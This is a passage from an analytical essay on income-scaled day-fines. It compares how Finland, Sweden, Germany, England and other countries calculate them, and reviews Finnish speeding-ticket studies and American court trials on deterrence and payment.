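Whether this argument succeeds depends on what the offender owes. If a fine is a debt for damage, everyone should pay the same, just as a broken window costs the same to replace whoever broke it. If a fine is hardship imposed as punishment, people who commit the same offence should suffer equally, and the same fine hurts a richer person less. The comparison with race seems weak on this second view, because income, unlike race, affects how much a fine hurts. The state could also do both, by charging everyone the same for the damage and adding a punishment scaled to income.

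The eighteenth-century Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria insisted on the same punishment for noblemen as for the humblest citizen. But he apparently did not think that a fine of the same amount punished rich and poor equally. Friedman quotes him as wanting physical punishments for attacks on people, so that the rich could not "set a price upon attempts made against the weak and the poor". According to Friedman, Beccaria never considered unequal fines.

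Another reply is that income is a poor measure of means. Someone with €5 million in shares that pay no dividends might live off savings and report an income of €1,000 a month. A fine of a fifth of a month's income would be €200, half of what the low earner pays. Swiss officials avoided this problem in 2010 by looking at a Ferrari driver's ability to pay. He was reportedly worth more than 20 million francs, and they fined him 299,000 francs for driving at 137 kilometres an hour where the limit was 80.

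Taking wealth into account gives people a reason to hide it. In their survey, Polinsky and Shavell mention hoarding cash, transferring assets to relatives and moving money offshore. *Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe* (Polinsky 2006) finds that the penalty for lying about one's wealth should equal the fine for the offence divided by the chance of an audit. With a €4,000 fine and audits of one claim in ten, that penalty is €40,000. Because audits cost money, the best policy may still let some people who could pay falsely claim that they can't. Beth Colgan, in the Iowa Law Review, recommends a more modest fix, letting courts depart from the standard formula when there is evidence that it misjudges what someone can pay.

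These are real problems with income as a measure, but a fixed fine is no better at reflecting how rich the offender is, since it takes €400 from both the shareholder and the low earner.

### A price or a prohibition?

Much of the disagreement is about whether society wants to put a price on the act or stop it. If overstaying in a parking space is like renting it for longer, a driver who covers the cost has done nothing wrong, and the price should be the same for everyone, as it is for petrol. In that case, scaling the fine with income makes things worse, because it stops rich drivers from overstaying even when they gain more than others lose. The exceptions are those already described, where people dislike risk or can't pay.

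If every instance of an offence did more harm than good and enforcement cost nothing, Becker would set the punishment high enough to eliminate the offence. On our road that takes a fine above €25 ÷ 0.02 = €1,250, which is why the €1,300 fine worked. According to a footnote in the 1984 paper, the same fine for rich and poor may deter everybody in this situation. So wanting to stop an act completely does not, on its own, justify income scaling. The case for scaling depends on also wanting to spare low earners a fine large enough to deter a banker.

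Which acts belong in which group depends partly on whether the offender's gain should count at all. Friedman counts it like anyone else's, but notes that the economists George Stigler and Gordon Tullock would give it no weight. Polinsky and Shavell observe in their survey that leaving it out calls for more deterrence, possibly complete. It seems reasonable to count ten minutes saved on the way to work, and much less reasonable to count the satisfaction of punching someone. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues mention another reason to want rich and poor to obey equally, which is that visible violations may invite more by suggesting that nobody enforces the rule. They also cite the legal scholar Robert Cooter's view that criminal law prohibits acts rather than pricing them.

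Supporters of day-fines usually have in mind fines that enforce prohibitions. Fixed fines let the rich "buy the right" to offend, according to Cambridge University Press' *Should the Rich Pay Higher Fines* (2021). The Dutch rapper Lil Kleine seemed to see it that way when he posted "I eat fines for breakfast" about his parking tickets, as University of Amsterdam's *Day Fines* (2023) recounts. Becker argues that every punishment is a price, and that six months in jail could be the price of stealing a car. He cites a cartoon in which a sign on a police car lists the fine per mile over the limit and invites drivers to choose a speed they can afford. He is right that an offender can treat any penalty as a price, but this view leaves out the difference between buying a right and being punished for an offence. Most people would not say that a car thief who has served six months had bought the right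 to steal the car.

Checking incomes costs money, even for acts that society wants to stop. In Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues' model, the best penalty is a fixed fine when the harm is small, a day-fine when it is moderate, and a non-monetary penalty such as prison when it is severe. An unpaid hour in a parking space is probably in the first group. A city that wants every driver to pay for parking could still sensibly decide that checking each one's income isn't worth the expense.

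## How do day-fines work in Finland, Sweden and elsewhere?

Finnish police can easily check a driver's income in the tax records while they write the ticket. That helps explain why Finland uses day-fines even for speeding, while Sweden and Germany use them for more serious offences but charge most speeding drivers a fixed sum.

### Why countries adopted day-fines

Finland introduced day-fines in 1921 and Sweden in 1931. According to *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?* (Kaila, 2026), the Finnish government wanted fines to treat people similarly whatever they earned, and it worried that the high inflation of the time would erode the deterrent effect of amounts written into law. Wages tend to rise with prices, so a fine tied to income keeps its value without parliament having to update the law. The name comes from the original value of one day-fine, the pay a worker would lose by spending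 a day in prison.

Deterrence was therefore part of the Finnish argument for day-fines from the start, but the worry was that inflation weakens fixed fines for everybody. Switzerland introduced day-fines in 2007, mostly to replace short prison sentences. About half of European countries now have some version of them. American courts experimented with day-fines, starting on Staten Island in 1988, but they never became common in the United States.

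### The Finnish calculation

The number of day-fines depends on the gravity of the offence and runs from 1 to 120, or up to 240 when a court punishes several offences together, according to Statistics Finland's *Fine*. Drivers who exceed the speed limit by 20 km/h or less pay a fixed fine of at most €200. Just above that, they usually get 10 to 12 day-fines, and the number rises in steps with their speed. Eriksson (2026) reported in *60 dagsböter för 158 km/h på 90-väg* that a man on the Finnish islands of Åland got 60 day-fines for driving at 158 km/h on a road with a limit of 90.

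*Chapter 2(a)* of the Finnish Criminal Code requires the daily amount to be reasonable given the offender's ability to pay, and treats a sixtieth of monthly income, after taxes and a deduction for basic living costs, as reasonable. Kaila writes the rule as

I = (Y − 255) / 60 − 3 × D

where I is the daily amount in euros, Y is net monthly income and D is the number of dependants. The daily amount can't fall below €6, according to Oikeus.fi's *Fines and other penalties*, a page on the Finnish justice system's public website. It has no upper limit.

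The table applies the formula to three drivers without dependants. The low earner's net income is the average for the bottom quarter of the income distribution in Kaila's data for 2015–2017, and the middle earner's is the average for the third quarter. The very high earner's income is invented.

| | Low earner | Middle earner | Very high earner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net monthly income | €1,105 | €2,505 | €100,000 |
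| After the €255 deduction | €850 | €2,250 | €99,745 |
| Daily amount | €14.17 | €37.50 | €1,662.42 |
| 12 day-fines (just over 20 km/h too fast) | €170, raised to €200 | €450 | €19,949 |
| Share of a month's income | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| 60 day-fines (the Åland case) | €850 | €2,250 | €99,745 |

A Finnish day-fine is one-sixtieth of a person's monthly net income after subtracting €255, so it is worth about half a day's income, despite its name. The Finnish government's 2016 bill, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laeiksi rikoslain 2 a ja 9 luvun muuttamisesta*, proposed doubling the day-fine by dividing by 30 instead, but the divisor is still 60.

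The low earner pays €200 for the smaller offence because an income-based speeding ticket can't be lower than the highest fixed one. This minimum can cancel the allowance for dependants. If the middle earner had two children, the fine would fall from €450 to €378. If the low earner had two children, the formula would give €98, but the ticket would still be €200.

The very high earner pays €200 for driving 20 km/h over the limit and almost €20,000 for driving 21 km/h over. Some Finnish politicians have criticised that jump, and Kaila uses it to study whether larger fines reduce reoffending.

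### Whose income, and from which year?

The formula needs an income figure that the offender can't easily manipulate. Finnish police can access tax data directly, and lying to them about income is a crime. According to Oikeus.fi, the figure includes wages, capital income, employer benefits, pensions and most social benefits. It also includes dividends that are exempt from income tax, under the decree *Valtioneuvoston asetus päiväsakon rahamäärästä annetun asetuksen 1 §:n muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2016). Without that rule, a business owner who took most of their income as tax-free dividends could pay a very small fine.

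Wealth is harder to include. Finland's 1999 decree on day-fines had a section on taxable wealth (Finlex, 1999), but the country abolished its wealth tax in 2006, and today's formula uses only income. The shareholder from the previous section, who has €5 million in shares that pay no dividends, would get a small fine in Finland too.

Tax records are also out of date by the time the police use them. In 2002 the Nokia executive Anssi Vanjoki was fined €116,000 for riding his motorcycle at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The police had used his 1999 income, which had since fallen sharply, and a court cut the fine by about 95 per cent. Changes in tax procedure could later have made it a matter of chance which year's income the police used. The Finnish government's bill *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi rikoslain 2 a luvun 2 §:n muuttamisesta* therefore proposed to set the year by decree and apply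 the same rule to everyone.

The ice hockey player Rasmus Ristolainen received one of the largest Finnish speeding fines, €120,680, in 2019. Kaila calls him the unofficial record holder and mentions no reduction on appeal. Vanjoki's case shows why such figures call for caution, since newspapers tend to report a fine on the day the police issue it, and fewer people hear about the appeal.

### What Finland is changing

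In September 2026 the Finnish government published a draft bill to raise the minimum daily amount from €6 to €10. Demokraatti's *Hallitus esittää korotusta päiväsakon vähimmäismäärään* (2026) says the increase is meant to make up for inflation since the last revision in 2002 and to make offenders bear more of the cost of crime. *Päiväsakkoon tulossa tuntuva korotus* (Isokivi, 2026) reports that the draft had become a government proposal by late October.

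Raising the minimum day-fine from €6 to €10 would affect only people with very low incomes. The minimum now applies to someone without dependants who has less than €615 a month after tax, and that threshold would rise to €855. Sixty day-fines would cost the poorest offenders €600, up from €360. Those on the minimum who receive 12 day-fines for speeding would pay the same as before, because 12 × €10 is still below the €200 floor.

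Some of the people affected won't be able to pay. Finnish courts can convert unpaid day-fines into prison time, at one day for every three day-fines, with a minimum of 4 days and a maximum of 40. The Ministry of Justice expects the higher minimum fine to increase the use of these sentences by 10 per cent, Demokraatti reports. The conversion depends on the number of day-fines, not their value in euros, so sixty unpaid day-fines mean 20 days in prison whatever the offender's income.

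Inflation has also eroded the deduction for living costs, which was 1,500 marks (about €252) in the 1999 decree and has barely changed since, although prices have risen a lot. Tying fines to income protected them against inflation in the middle and at the top of the scale, but the fixed amounts at the bottom still have to be updated separately.

A separate reform concerns who may impose the fines. Finnish police can currently impose up to 20 day-fines without a prosecutor or court. The government wanted to raise this limit to 60, but parliament's law committee unanimously recommended 40 to protect people's legal rights, according to Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 62/2026 rd* (2026). For the very high earner in the table, a limit of 40 would raise the largest fine police could impose from about €33,000 to about €66,000. The president signed the reform in July 2026, and it takes effect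 next summer, according to Valtioneuvosto's *Sakkomenettelyn uudistaminen nopeuttaa rikosasioiden käsittelyä* (2026).

### Sweden's ceiling

Swedish courts impose 30 to 150 day-fines for a single offence. Each is worth 50 to 1,000 kronor, depending on the offender's income, wealth and dependants, according to a motion published by the Swedish parliament. The most anyone can pay for one offence is therefore 150,000 kronor (150 × 1,000), or roughly €14,000.

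Swedish prosecutors usually set the daily amount at about a thousandth of yearly income before tax, so fines scale with income for most people but reach the ceiling at around a million kronor a year. A senior doctor may earn that much, and would pay the same as a billionaire for the same number of day-fines. For 60 day-fines, the very high earner in the Finnish table would pay at most 60,000 kronor (about €5,500) in Sweden, compared with almost €100,000 in Finland.

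According to the motion, inflation lowers the ceiling in real terms every year, so punishment becomes milder for people with large incomes. Finland wanted to avoid this problem in 1921.

Sweden does not use day-fines for ordinary speeding tickets, which are fixed sums that rise with the driver's speed. In the 2022/23 parliamentary session, the Social Democrat Haider submitted a motion, *Progressiva böter vid fortkörning*, asking for an inquiry into income-based speeding fines with a minimum amount, and cited Finland as a model. She thinks it unreasonable for an assistant nurse to pay as much as the head of a large company. Another motion published by the Riksdag would make speeding punishable by day-fines because speeding puts other road users at the same risk whatever the driver earns. Opponents of income-based fines argue that because the risk is the same, the fine should not depend on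 income.

Under Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i brottsbalken* (2025), a law of 4 December 2025, Swedish courts may convert unpaid fines into one to three months in prison. The minimum was previously fourteen days. The law did not change the limits on the daily amount.

### Denmark, Germany and Poland

| | Number of days | Most that one offence can cost | Are ordinary speeding fines day-fines? | Prison for non-payment |
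|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1–120 | Two months' net income, less deductions | Yes, above 20 km/h over the limit | 4–40 days |
| Sweden | 30–150 | 150,000 kronor | No | 1–3 months |
| Denmark | 1–60 | About 60 days' income | No | Up to 60 days |
| Germany | 5–360 | €10.8 million | No | One day for every two day-fines |

Denmark reserves day-fines for offences in its penal code, which excludes most traffic offences. Drink-driving fines are an exception in practice, since they also rise with income. For many other fixed fines, Danish authorities halve the amount for people with low incomes. This removes some of the unequal burden without requiring authorities to assess the incomes of rich people, but it doesn't deter rich people who don't mind paying the full fine.

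A German day-fine is roughly a day's net income, up to €30,000, a ceiling so high that it hardly ever matters. Courts may estimate the income of someone who doesn't disclose it. The system's main limit is that it covers only crimes, and ordinary speeding is an administrative offence with a fixed fine. The footballer Marco Reus paid several fixed speeding fines before the police noticed, in 2014, that he had never had a driving licence. Driving without one is a crime, so he was given 90 day-fines of €6,000 each, or €540,000, based on his income.

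Poland's justice ministry wants to raise the daily rates tenfold, Money.pl's *Koniec grzywien po 100 zł. Ministerstwo chce nowych stawek* (2026) reported in July. The minimum fine would normally rise from 100 to 1,000 złoty, and the maximum could reach 10.8 million złoty (roughly €2.5 million).

### England's unit fines

England and Wales introduced day-fines, called unit fines, in October 1992 and abandoned them within a year. The Criminal Justice Act 1991 required magistrates, who deal with less serious crimes, to set most fines in units. They gave each offence between 1 and 50 units according to its seriousness, and set each unit between £4 and £100 according to the offender's weekly disposable income.

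The government had tested the idea in four magistrates' courts, where it worked fairly well, but the value of a unit varied much less in those trials than under the Act. Under the Act, one person could pay 25 times as much as another for the same offence, and offenders with comfortable but ordinary incomes were near the top of the scale. Newspapers easily found pairs of offenders whose fines looked absurd side by side.

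The best-known case was a man fined £1,200 for dropping a crisp packet. He hadn't given the court details of his income, and magistrates could charge the highest rate when this information was missing. Once the court knew his income, the fine fell to £48. Both fines equal 12 units, first at the top rate of £100 and then at the bottom rate of £4, so the court's view of the littering hadn't changed.

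Charging the highest rate to people who fail to return a form makes sense, because rich offenders would otherwise gain by not returning it. But many of the people who fail to return it are disorganised or poor, and they then get the largest fines under a rule aimed at the rich. This problem hardly arises in Finland, because the police already have the tax data.

Magistrates disliked having to follow a formula, and some resigned. In May 1993 the Home Secretary, Kenneth Clarke, announced that he would abolish unit fines, and the Criminal Justice Act 1993 did so that autumn. Courts still had to consider an offender's means, but without a set calculation. Later sentencing guidelines brought back fines expressed as a share of weekly income. Under these guidelines, magistrates should assume an ordinary income when an offender provides no information.

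The missing income data probably contributed more to the English scheme's failure than the steep scale did, because it produced fines that even people who thought the rich should pay more could not defend. Finland's scale has no upper limit, and Finns seem broadly satisfied with it. The speed of the change can't have helped either. Finns had decades to get used to day-fines before anyone received a six-figure speeding ticket, while English magistrates got a new formula and a wide range of fines all at once.

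### What day-fines depend on

Even countries with good tax records don't always use them. According to another motion published by Riksdagen, no binding rule requires Swedish courts to use current and verified figures for income, wealth and debts when they set day-fines, and practice varies between courts. Its sponsors are criticising a government they oppose, but the problem is plausible. If a court underestimates someone's daily amount by half, a person sentenced to 100 day-fines pays what 50 should have cost, however serious the judge thought the offence was.

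A ceiling limits the damage when a court overestimates someone's income. A Swedish court that wrongly believes someone is a billionaire can charge them at most 1,000 kronor a day, whereas the same mistake in Finland could be very expensive until someone corrects it. But a ceiling also stops the fine from rising with income for the high earners whom day-fines are supposed to reach.

Day-fines also need a particular person whose income the authorities can look up. Finnish police count only the driver's own income. If the very high earner's spouse has no income and drives the family car 21 km/h too fast, the ticket is €200. If the very high earner is driving, it is about €19,913, because having a dependent spouse takes €3 off each of the 12 day-fines. The household is equally rich in both cases, so the fine reflects the burden on the person who broke the law and only roughly how much the money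 will be missed. The rule also gives families a reason to disagree about who was driving. A company has no monthly salary or dependants to put into the formula, and Finland and Sweden have separate rules for fining companies.

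## Do income-scaled fines change behaviour?

A large fine can deter people from offending in the first place, or change how someone behaves after paying it. Day-fines could have one effect without the other. Researchers can study both effects using Finland's speeding fines, because a driver caught at 21 km/h over the limit can owe hundreds of euros more than one caught at 20 km/h over.

The most detailed evidence comes from Kaila, an economist at the University of Glasgow, who matched Finnish police records of speeding tickets from 2018 to May 2020 with the drivers' tax data. He used only tickets from automatic cameras, because officers who stop drivers sometimes write down a lower speed than they measured.

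### Who gets speeding tickets in Finland

Finland has data close to what Stockholm lacks. Among Finnish adults in households with a car, high earners were much more likely to get a speeding ticket than low earners. Around 15 per cent of those with middle incomes got at least one over about two and a half years. For crimes other than traffic offences, poorer people appeared in police records more often.

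In Finland, the gap between rich and poor in tickets per person was also wider for fixed fines than for income-based ones. This fits the claim that fixed fines deter the rich less than the poor, but it doesn't prove it. Kaila didn't count tickets per kilometre driven, and high earners may drive more. The two kinds of ticket are also for different speeds, and people who drive 10 km/h too fast may differ from those who drive 30 km/h too fast.

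### The cluster that should be there

A driver in the top quarter of incomes who would like to drive at 122 km/h where the limit is 100 faces a ticket of roughly €700. At 120 km/h the ticket is €200, and slowing down by 2 km/h adds about half a second per kilometre. In Becker's model, where drivers weigh the gain from speeding against the expected penalty, some of these drivers should slow to just below the cutoff of 20 km/h over the limit. A graph of everyone's speed would then have a hump just below the cutoff and a dip just above it, which economists call bunching.

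Kaila found no bunching just below the cutoff. Around 500 roadside stations in Finland measure the speed of every passing car, and the number of cars falls smoothly as speed rises past the cutoff. These stations don't identify drivers, so a few high earners who slowed down could be hidden among the many people for whom the cutoff makes little difference. (Someone with less than about €1,455 a month after tax pays €200 on either side of it.) Kaila therefore also sorted camera tickets by the driver's income. The distribution of speeds was as smooth in the top quarter as in the others, although the fine for these drivers rose by about €500 at the cutoff.

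Most of the roadside stations have no speed camera nearby, so drivers there had less reason to worry about being caught. But at one station that does have a camera, on a ring road through Helsinki and Espoo, drivers kept close to the speed limit and still didn't cluster below the cutoff.

This clearly contradicts the simple model, which predicts that people respond to a sudden jump in price. But the smooth distribution of speeds shows only that drivers don't respond to the exact point where the fine begins to depend on income. The threat of income-based fines could still affect how Finns drive. Drivers who stay near the limit because they vaguely know that tickets can be enormous would not create a hump in the distribution at 20 km/h over. To detect that kind of caution, researchers would have to compare Finnish drivers with similar drivers under fixed fines.

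### After the ticket arrives

The lack of bunching made it easier for researchers to compare drivers on either side of the cutoff. Since drivers weren't aiming for it, whether someone near it ended up just above or just below was close to chance. A driver going 21 km/h over the limit is probably much like one going 20 over, except that the faster driver gets a larger fine.

A regression discontinuity design uses this kind of near-chance difference. The researcher plots later offences against speed, fits a trend on each side of the cutoff, and measures any jump between the two trends at the cutoff. If nothing else changes there, the jump is the effect of the larger fine. Licence suspension rules, for example, are the same on both sides.

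Kaila checked whether the two groups were alike on 18 characteristics, such as age, income and earlier offences. Three differed by more than chance would normally explain, but a combined index of these characteristics predicted the same risk of reoffending for both groups. He also repeated the analysis at speeds where the fine doesn't jump and found no effects.

Drivers just above the cutoff paid €204 more on average. The table shows the share of drivers with the smaller fine who committed another recorded traffic offence, and how much that share differed among drivers with the larger fine. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from Kaila's standard errors.

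| Months since the ticket | Reoffended after the smaller fine | Effect of the larger fine, percentage points | Range | Tickets compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.8% | −1.7 | −3.3 to −0.1 | 23,026 |
| 5 | 12.0% | −2.9 | −4.9 to −0.9 | 23,026 |
| 6 | 13.7% | −2.1 | −3.9 to −0.3 | 31,912 |
| 9 | 19.2% | −2.8 | −5.0 to −0.6 | 27,715 |
| 12 | 24.2% | −1.1 | −3.6 to +1.4 | 30,592 |

Between four and eight months after the ticket, the larger fine had cut reoffending by 2 to 3 percentage points, or very roughly a fifth. By twelve months the estimated reduction was about 1 point. Each figure counts everyone who had reoffended by that time, so the shrinking gap means that some drivers with the larger fine had only delayed their next offence. Kaila calls the evidence that the effect fades suggestive, which seems right, because the range at twelve months still includes an effect as large as the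 one at nine months.

He also found no effect on accidents, but accidents are so rare that he could have detected only a very large effect. The study therefore shows that an extra €200 makes people commit fewer recorded traffic offences for some months, but not whether this makes the roads measurably safer.

Kaila cites other researchers who disagree about whether the size of a speeding ticket matters. Libor Dušek and Christian Traxler found that getting a ticket reduced later speeding, but that a larger ticket did no more than a smaller one. The fines in their study were only about $40 to $85, so the difference may have been too small for drivers to care about. Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello found that higher fines did reduce later speeding.

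### Did high earners respond more?

The average of €204 hides very different increases. Kaila split the drivers into four income groups, with about 8,000 tickets in each.

| Income group | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the fine at the cutoff | €52 | €103 | €187 | €499 |
| Effect on reoffending within six months, percentage points | +0.1 | −2.4 | −2.8 | −4.5 |
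| Range | −3.8 to +4.0 | −5.9 to +1.1 | −5.9 to +0.3 | −8.0 to −1.0 |
| Effect per €100 of extra fine | +0.2 | −2.3 | −1.5 | −0.9 |

The drivers with the largest increases changed their behaviour the most, as supporters of day-fines would hope, but the study can't rule out that all four groups responded equally. The gap between the highest and lowest groups is 4.6 points, with a margin of error of just over 5 points either way. Only the highest group's range excludes zero.

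High earners might also respond more to any fine, perhaps because they have more to lose from a record of offences. Kaila tested this at 15 km/h over the limit, where the fixed fine rises by the same small amount for everyone. Reoffending changed only slightly there, by similar amounts in all four groups. This suggests the highest-earning group responded to the size of its income-based fines, although these estimates are imprecise too.

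The last row of the table shows that each extra €100 changed the behaviour of the highest group less than that of the two middle groups. If that is right, a high earner needs a larger fine to produce the same change, as the diminishing value of money would suggest. The estimates overlap, so the result is tentative, but it is about the most direct evidence there is that a fine has to grow with income to have the same effect.

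### Ignorance or a heavy foot?

Drivers may have missed the cutoff because they didn't know about it, or because they knew and decided it wasn't worth the trouble. Speedometers are imprecise, the police subtract 3 km/h from the measured speed (3 per cent at higher speeds) to allow for error, and someone who wants to stay at exactly 20 km/h over the limit has to keep checking.

Both explanations predict a smooth distribution of speeds, but they differ on how drivers behave after a ticket. A driver who already knew the rules and accepted the risk learns nothing from being fined, and so has no reason to drive differently afterwards. Because people did change after a larger fine, Kaila concludes that at least some of them hadn't known what speeding would cost. Drivers whose incomes had recently risen, who are the most likely to be surprised by the size of the fine, also responded more strongly.

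Imprecise driving is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Traxler and colleagues (2018), whom Kaila cites, found that drivers' speeds clearly bunch just below the steps in Germany's speeding fines, so drivers there can evidently control their speed well enough when they know where a step is. German fines are the same for everyone and rarely change, whereas the size of the Finnish step depends on each driver's income and dependants. The two countries differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests a disadvantage of income scaling. A fine that is different for every driver is harder to learn about from friends, signs or newspapers, so drivers are less likely to know about it and slow down.

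Kaila's explanation is that drivers assume fines rise in a straight line with speed, whatever the actual rules are. Suppose a driver thinks speeding costs €10 for each km/h over the limit. They expect a €210 ticket at 21 over and don't know that the fine jumps there, so they see no reason to slow down to 20. If they then get a €700 ticket, they conclude that the fine is more like €33 per km/h and drive more slowly. If their next ticket is small, they lower their estimate and speed up again, which would explain why the effect fades.

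A simpler possibility is that a painful fine is vivid at first but gradually forgotten. Kaila accepts that memory could explain both the response and its fading, but not why drivers didn't bunch below the cutoff before they were fined. People who reoffended after an income-based fine still didn't bunch there, which also fits his account. They seem to have learned that speeding is expensive, but not at what speed it becomes so.

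### A flat fine with the same effect

If larger fines reduce reoffending, a government could also raise them for everyone. Kaila estimates that a flat increase of €215 at the cutoff would prevent as much reoffending in total as the income-based increases do now. It would also shift the burden and the change in behaviour from one group to another:

| | Income-based increase | Flat increase of €215 |
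|---|---|---|
| Fine as share of a month's net income, lowest group | 25% | 41% |
| The same share, highest group | 15% | 9% |
| Effect on reoffending, second group | −2.4 points | −5.0 points |
| Effect on reoffending, highest group | −4.5 points | −1.9 points |

The €215 comes from the same uncertain estimates for each income group, and it falls to €153 under a different assumption about the lowest group, for whom the data are weakest. The calculation also covers only people near the cutoff who have already had a ticket. Even so, it suggests that Finland could get the same total reduction without income scaling. Scaling spares low earners a fine of €415, which is an argument about equal burden. It also shifts more of the reduction to high earners, who speed more to begin with. This is an argument about deterrence, but it matters only to someone who cares which drivers slow down as well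 as how many.

### Reasons for scaling that the data don't support

Payne and Kaila tested four possible reasons for income-based fines: making offenders cover the harm they do, redistributing money, getting rich and poor to obey equally, and punishing offenders in proportion to their means. On that basis, they conclude that Finland's fines rise too steeply with income.

They reject the first because, in an analysis based on job losses, additional speeding cost less when the offender's income was higher. A fine that covered only the harm would therefore be smaller for a richer driver.

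Their argument about redistribution starts from a theory associated with the economist James Mirrlees, in which the government would like to tax people according to their ability to earn but can observe only what they actually earn. The government already taxes income, so a speeding fine can improve on the income tax only if speeding reveals something about earning ability that income doesn't.

High earners speed more, but that could be because having money makes people speed or because people who can earn a lot also like driving fast. To separate the two, Payne and Kaila followed the same people as their earnings changed, and also looked at people who received inheritances, which made them richer without making them better at earning. These comparisons give the effect of money itself, which the researchers then subtracted from the overall difference in speeding between high and low earners.

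Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people who earn €1,000 a month more than others get 10 more tickets per thousand drivers, but that when drivers' own incomes rise by €1,000 a month, they get 14 more per thousand. Subtracting the effect of money (14) from the total difference (10) leaves −4, which would mean that people with a greater ability to earn are slightly less inclined to speed than others with the same amount of money.

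Payne and Kaila found a negative remainder, which means that among people with the same high income, those who speed tend to have less earning ability than those who don't. A government that wanted to take more from people with greater earning ability would therefore fine these speeders less and raise the money in other ways. On this argument, the rich should pay lower speeding fines, which is the opposite of what people who see day-fines as a progressive tax want. But the conclusion depends on the theory as well as the data, and someone who thinks redistribution should be based on what people have, rather than what they could earn, has no reason to accept it.

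The researchers used a survey to study equal obedience and proportional punishment. Respondents chose between fixed and income-based speeding fines. The income-based versions varied in how steeply the fines rose and in how rich and poor drivers would respond to them. Leaving aside any value they put on redistribution, respondents were willing on average to give up €144 million in government revenue to have income-based fines, or about €26 for every person in Finland.

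How much respondents would give up for income-based fines hardly depended on what the fines did. If they had wanted rich and poor to obey equally, they should have placed a higher value on the versions that achieved this. If they had wanted punishment in proportion to income, how steeply the fines rose with income should have mattered. Neither was the case. Payne and Kaila think people may prefer income-based fines for their own sake, or may have some practical reason that the study left out. Respondents may also have liked the general idea and paid little attention to the details, which happens in surveys about unfamiliar policies. The popularity of day-fines in Finland is not evidence that they change how people drive.

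### The American trials

American courts tested day-fines in the late 1980s and early 1990s, mostly to find out whether judges could use them and offenders would pay them. The trials provide much more evidence about payment than about reoffending, and someone who pays a fine promptly may still reoffend.

| | Staten Island, 1988–89 | Milwaukee, 1989 | Maricopa County, 1991–92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the day-fine replaced | Fixed fine | Fixed fine | Mostly ordinary probation |
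| Paid in full, day-fine against comparison | 85% or 71% against 76% | 37% against 25% | 53% against 20% |
| Reoffending, day-fine against comparison | Not measured | 34% against 33% | 11.0% against 17.3% |

On Staten Island in New York, judges replaced about two-thirds of their fixed fines with day-fines for a year. Winterfield and Hillsman (1993), in *The Staten Island Day-Fine Project*, compared the results with the year before and found that the average fine rose from $206 to $258. State law capped fines at amounts set in 1965, and without those caps the average day-fine would have been $441.

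The court also randomly assigned day-fine cases to either its old collection method or a new one with individual payment plans and quick reminders. Under the new method, 85 per cent of offenders eventually paid in full, compared with 71 per cent under the old method and 76 per cent the year before. These differences could be due to chance. But 6 per cent paid nothing under the new method, compared with 26 per cent under the old one, and that gap is too large to be due to chance. Offenders took about twice as long to pay day-fines as they had taken to pay the smaller fixed fines. So people could pay fines that reflected their income, but the collection method seems to have mattered more than how the court calculated the amount.

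Milwaukee provides the cleanest comparison of reoffending under the two kinds of fine. Judges in the municipal court alternated between day-fines and fixed fines every two weeks for twelve weeks. According to RAND, an American research organisation that reviewed the trial, 192 people got day-fines and 138 got fixed fines. Over nine months, 34 per cent of the day-fine group and 33 per cent of the fixed-fine group reoffended. With groups this small, the true difference could be 10 percentage points in either direction.

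The Milwaukee judges rarely set day-fines above the usual fixed amount, so the scheme mostly lowered fines for poor people. The average day-fine was $72, compared with $112 for fixed fines. The trial is therefore some evidence that courts can fine low earners less without more of them reoffending, but it did not test whether larger fines deter rich people. The court also collected an estimated 31 per cent less than it would have from fixed fines.

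RAND evaluated a day-fine programme in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix. Judges there gave day-fines to people convicted of relatively minor felonies and some misdemeanours, who would otherwise mostly have gone on probation. RAND matched 188 of them with 188 similar offenders whose judges weren't taking part. Within a year, 96 per cent of the day-fine group had paid something, compared with 77 per cent of the others. Among those who paid, the average was $694 in the day-fine group and $447 in the other.

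Fewer people in the day-fine group were arrested again, but the difference of 6.3 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7. The comparison group also had somewhat more serious records, although RAND got similar results after adjusting for this. *The FARE Probation Experiment*, a later article on the same programme, concludes that the programme maintained public safety, which seems about right. The trial suggests that a fine can replace probation for low-risk offenders without increasing crime. It can't show whether scaling the fine to income made any difference, because the comparison group was supervised by probation officers rather than given fixed fines.

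The day-fine group also broke the conditions of their sentence less often, but a smaller share of them were still under supervision, with conditions they could break. Within a year, 55 per cent had completed their sentence, compared with 11 per cent of the others.

Later research has added little to these trials. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy (WSIPP) pooled the research on day-fines and found two usable estimates of their effect on payment and only one, based on 191 people, of their effect on crime. Neither effect was statistically significant.

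More recent experiments concern how authorities collect fines. Dusek, Pardo and Traxler (2020), in *Salience, Incentives, and Timely Compliance*, randomly varied the wording of 80,000 speeding tickets. Drivers were more likely to pay when the ticket stressed the penalty for paying late, but stressing the deadline alone made no difference. *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* finds that drivers are less likely to pay on time when the ticket takes longer to arrive. Like the Finnish results, these suggest that people respond to clearly presented penalties, but they don't show whether drivers slowed down.

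### The very rich

None of this research covers the people whose fines make the news. The highest income group in Kaila's study took home about €4,700 a month on average, which is comfortable but not rich. For the very high earner in the earlier Finnish example, the fine jumps by nearly €20,000 at the cutoff. If every extra €100 cut reoffending by 0.9 percentage points, as it did in the highest income group, that jump would cut it by about 178 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate holds for increases of a few hundred euros but can't be used to predict the effect of increases in the tens of thousands.

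Kaila's four groups also can't show whether a fine of a fifth of a month's income matters less to a millionaire than to a teacher, because each group consists mostly of people for whom €500 is a noticeable loss. The American trials can't show this either, because offenders in Maricopa County earned around $1,000 a month and state caps protected better-off offenders on Staten Island from the largest fines.

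Rich drivers in Finland also risk losing their licence. Three speeding tickets in a year bring a suspension of 6 to 18 weeks, whatever the driver earns. A millionaire who drives more carefully after a €100,000 ticket may be responding to the fine or to the risk that two more tickets will bring a suspension. Separating the two effects would require many very rich drivers on both sides of the cutoff, and the data probably included only a handful, even though they covered every camera ticket in Finland over two years.

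## Does the case for day-fines carry over from people to companies?

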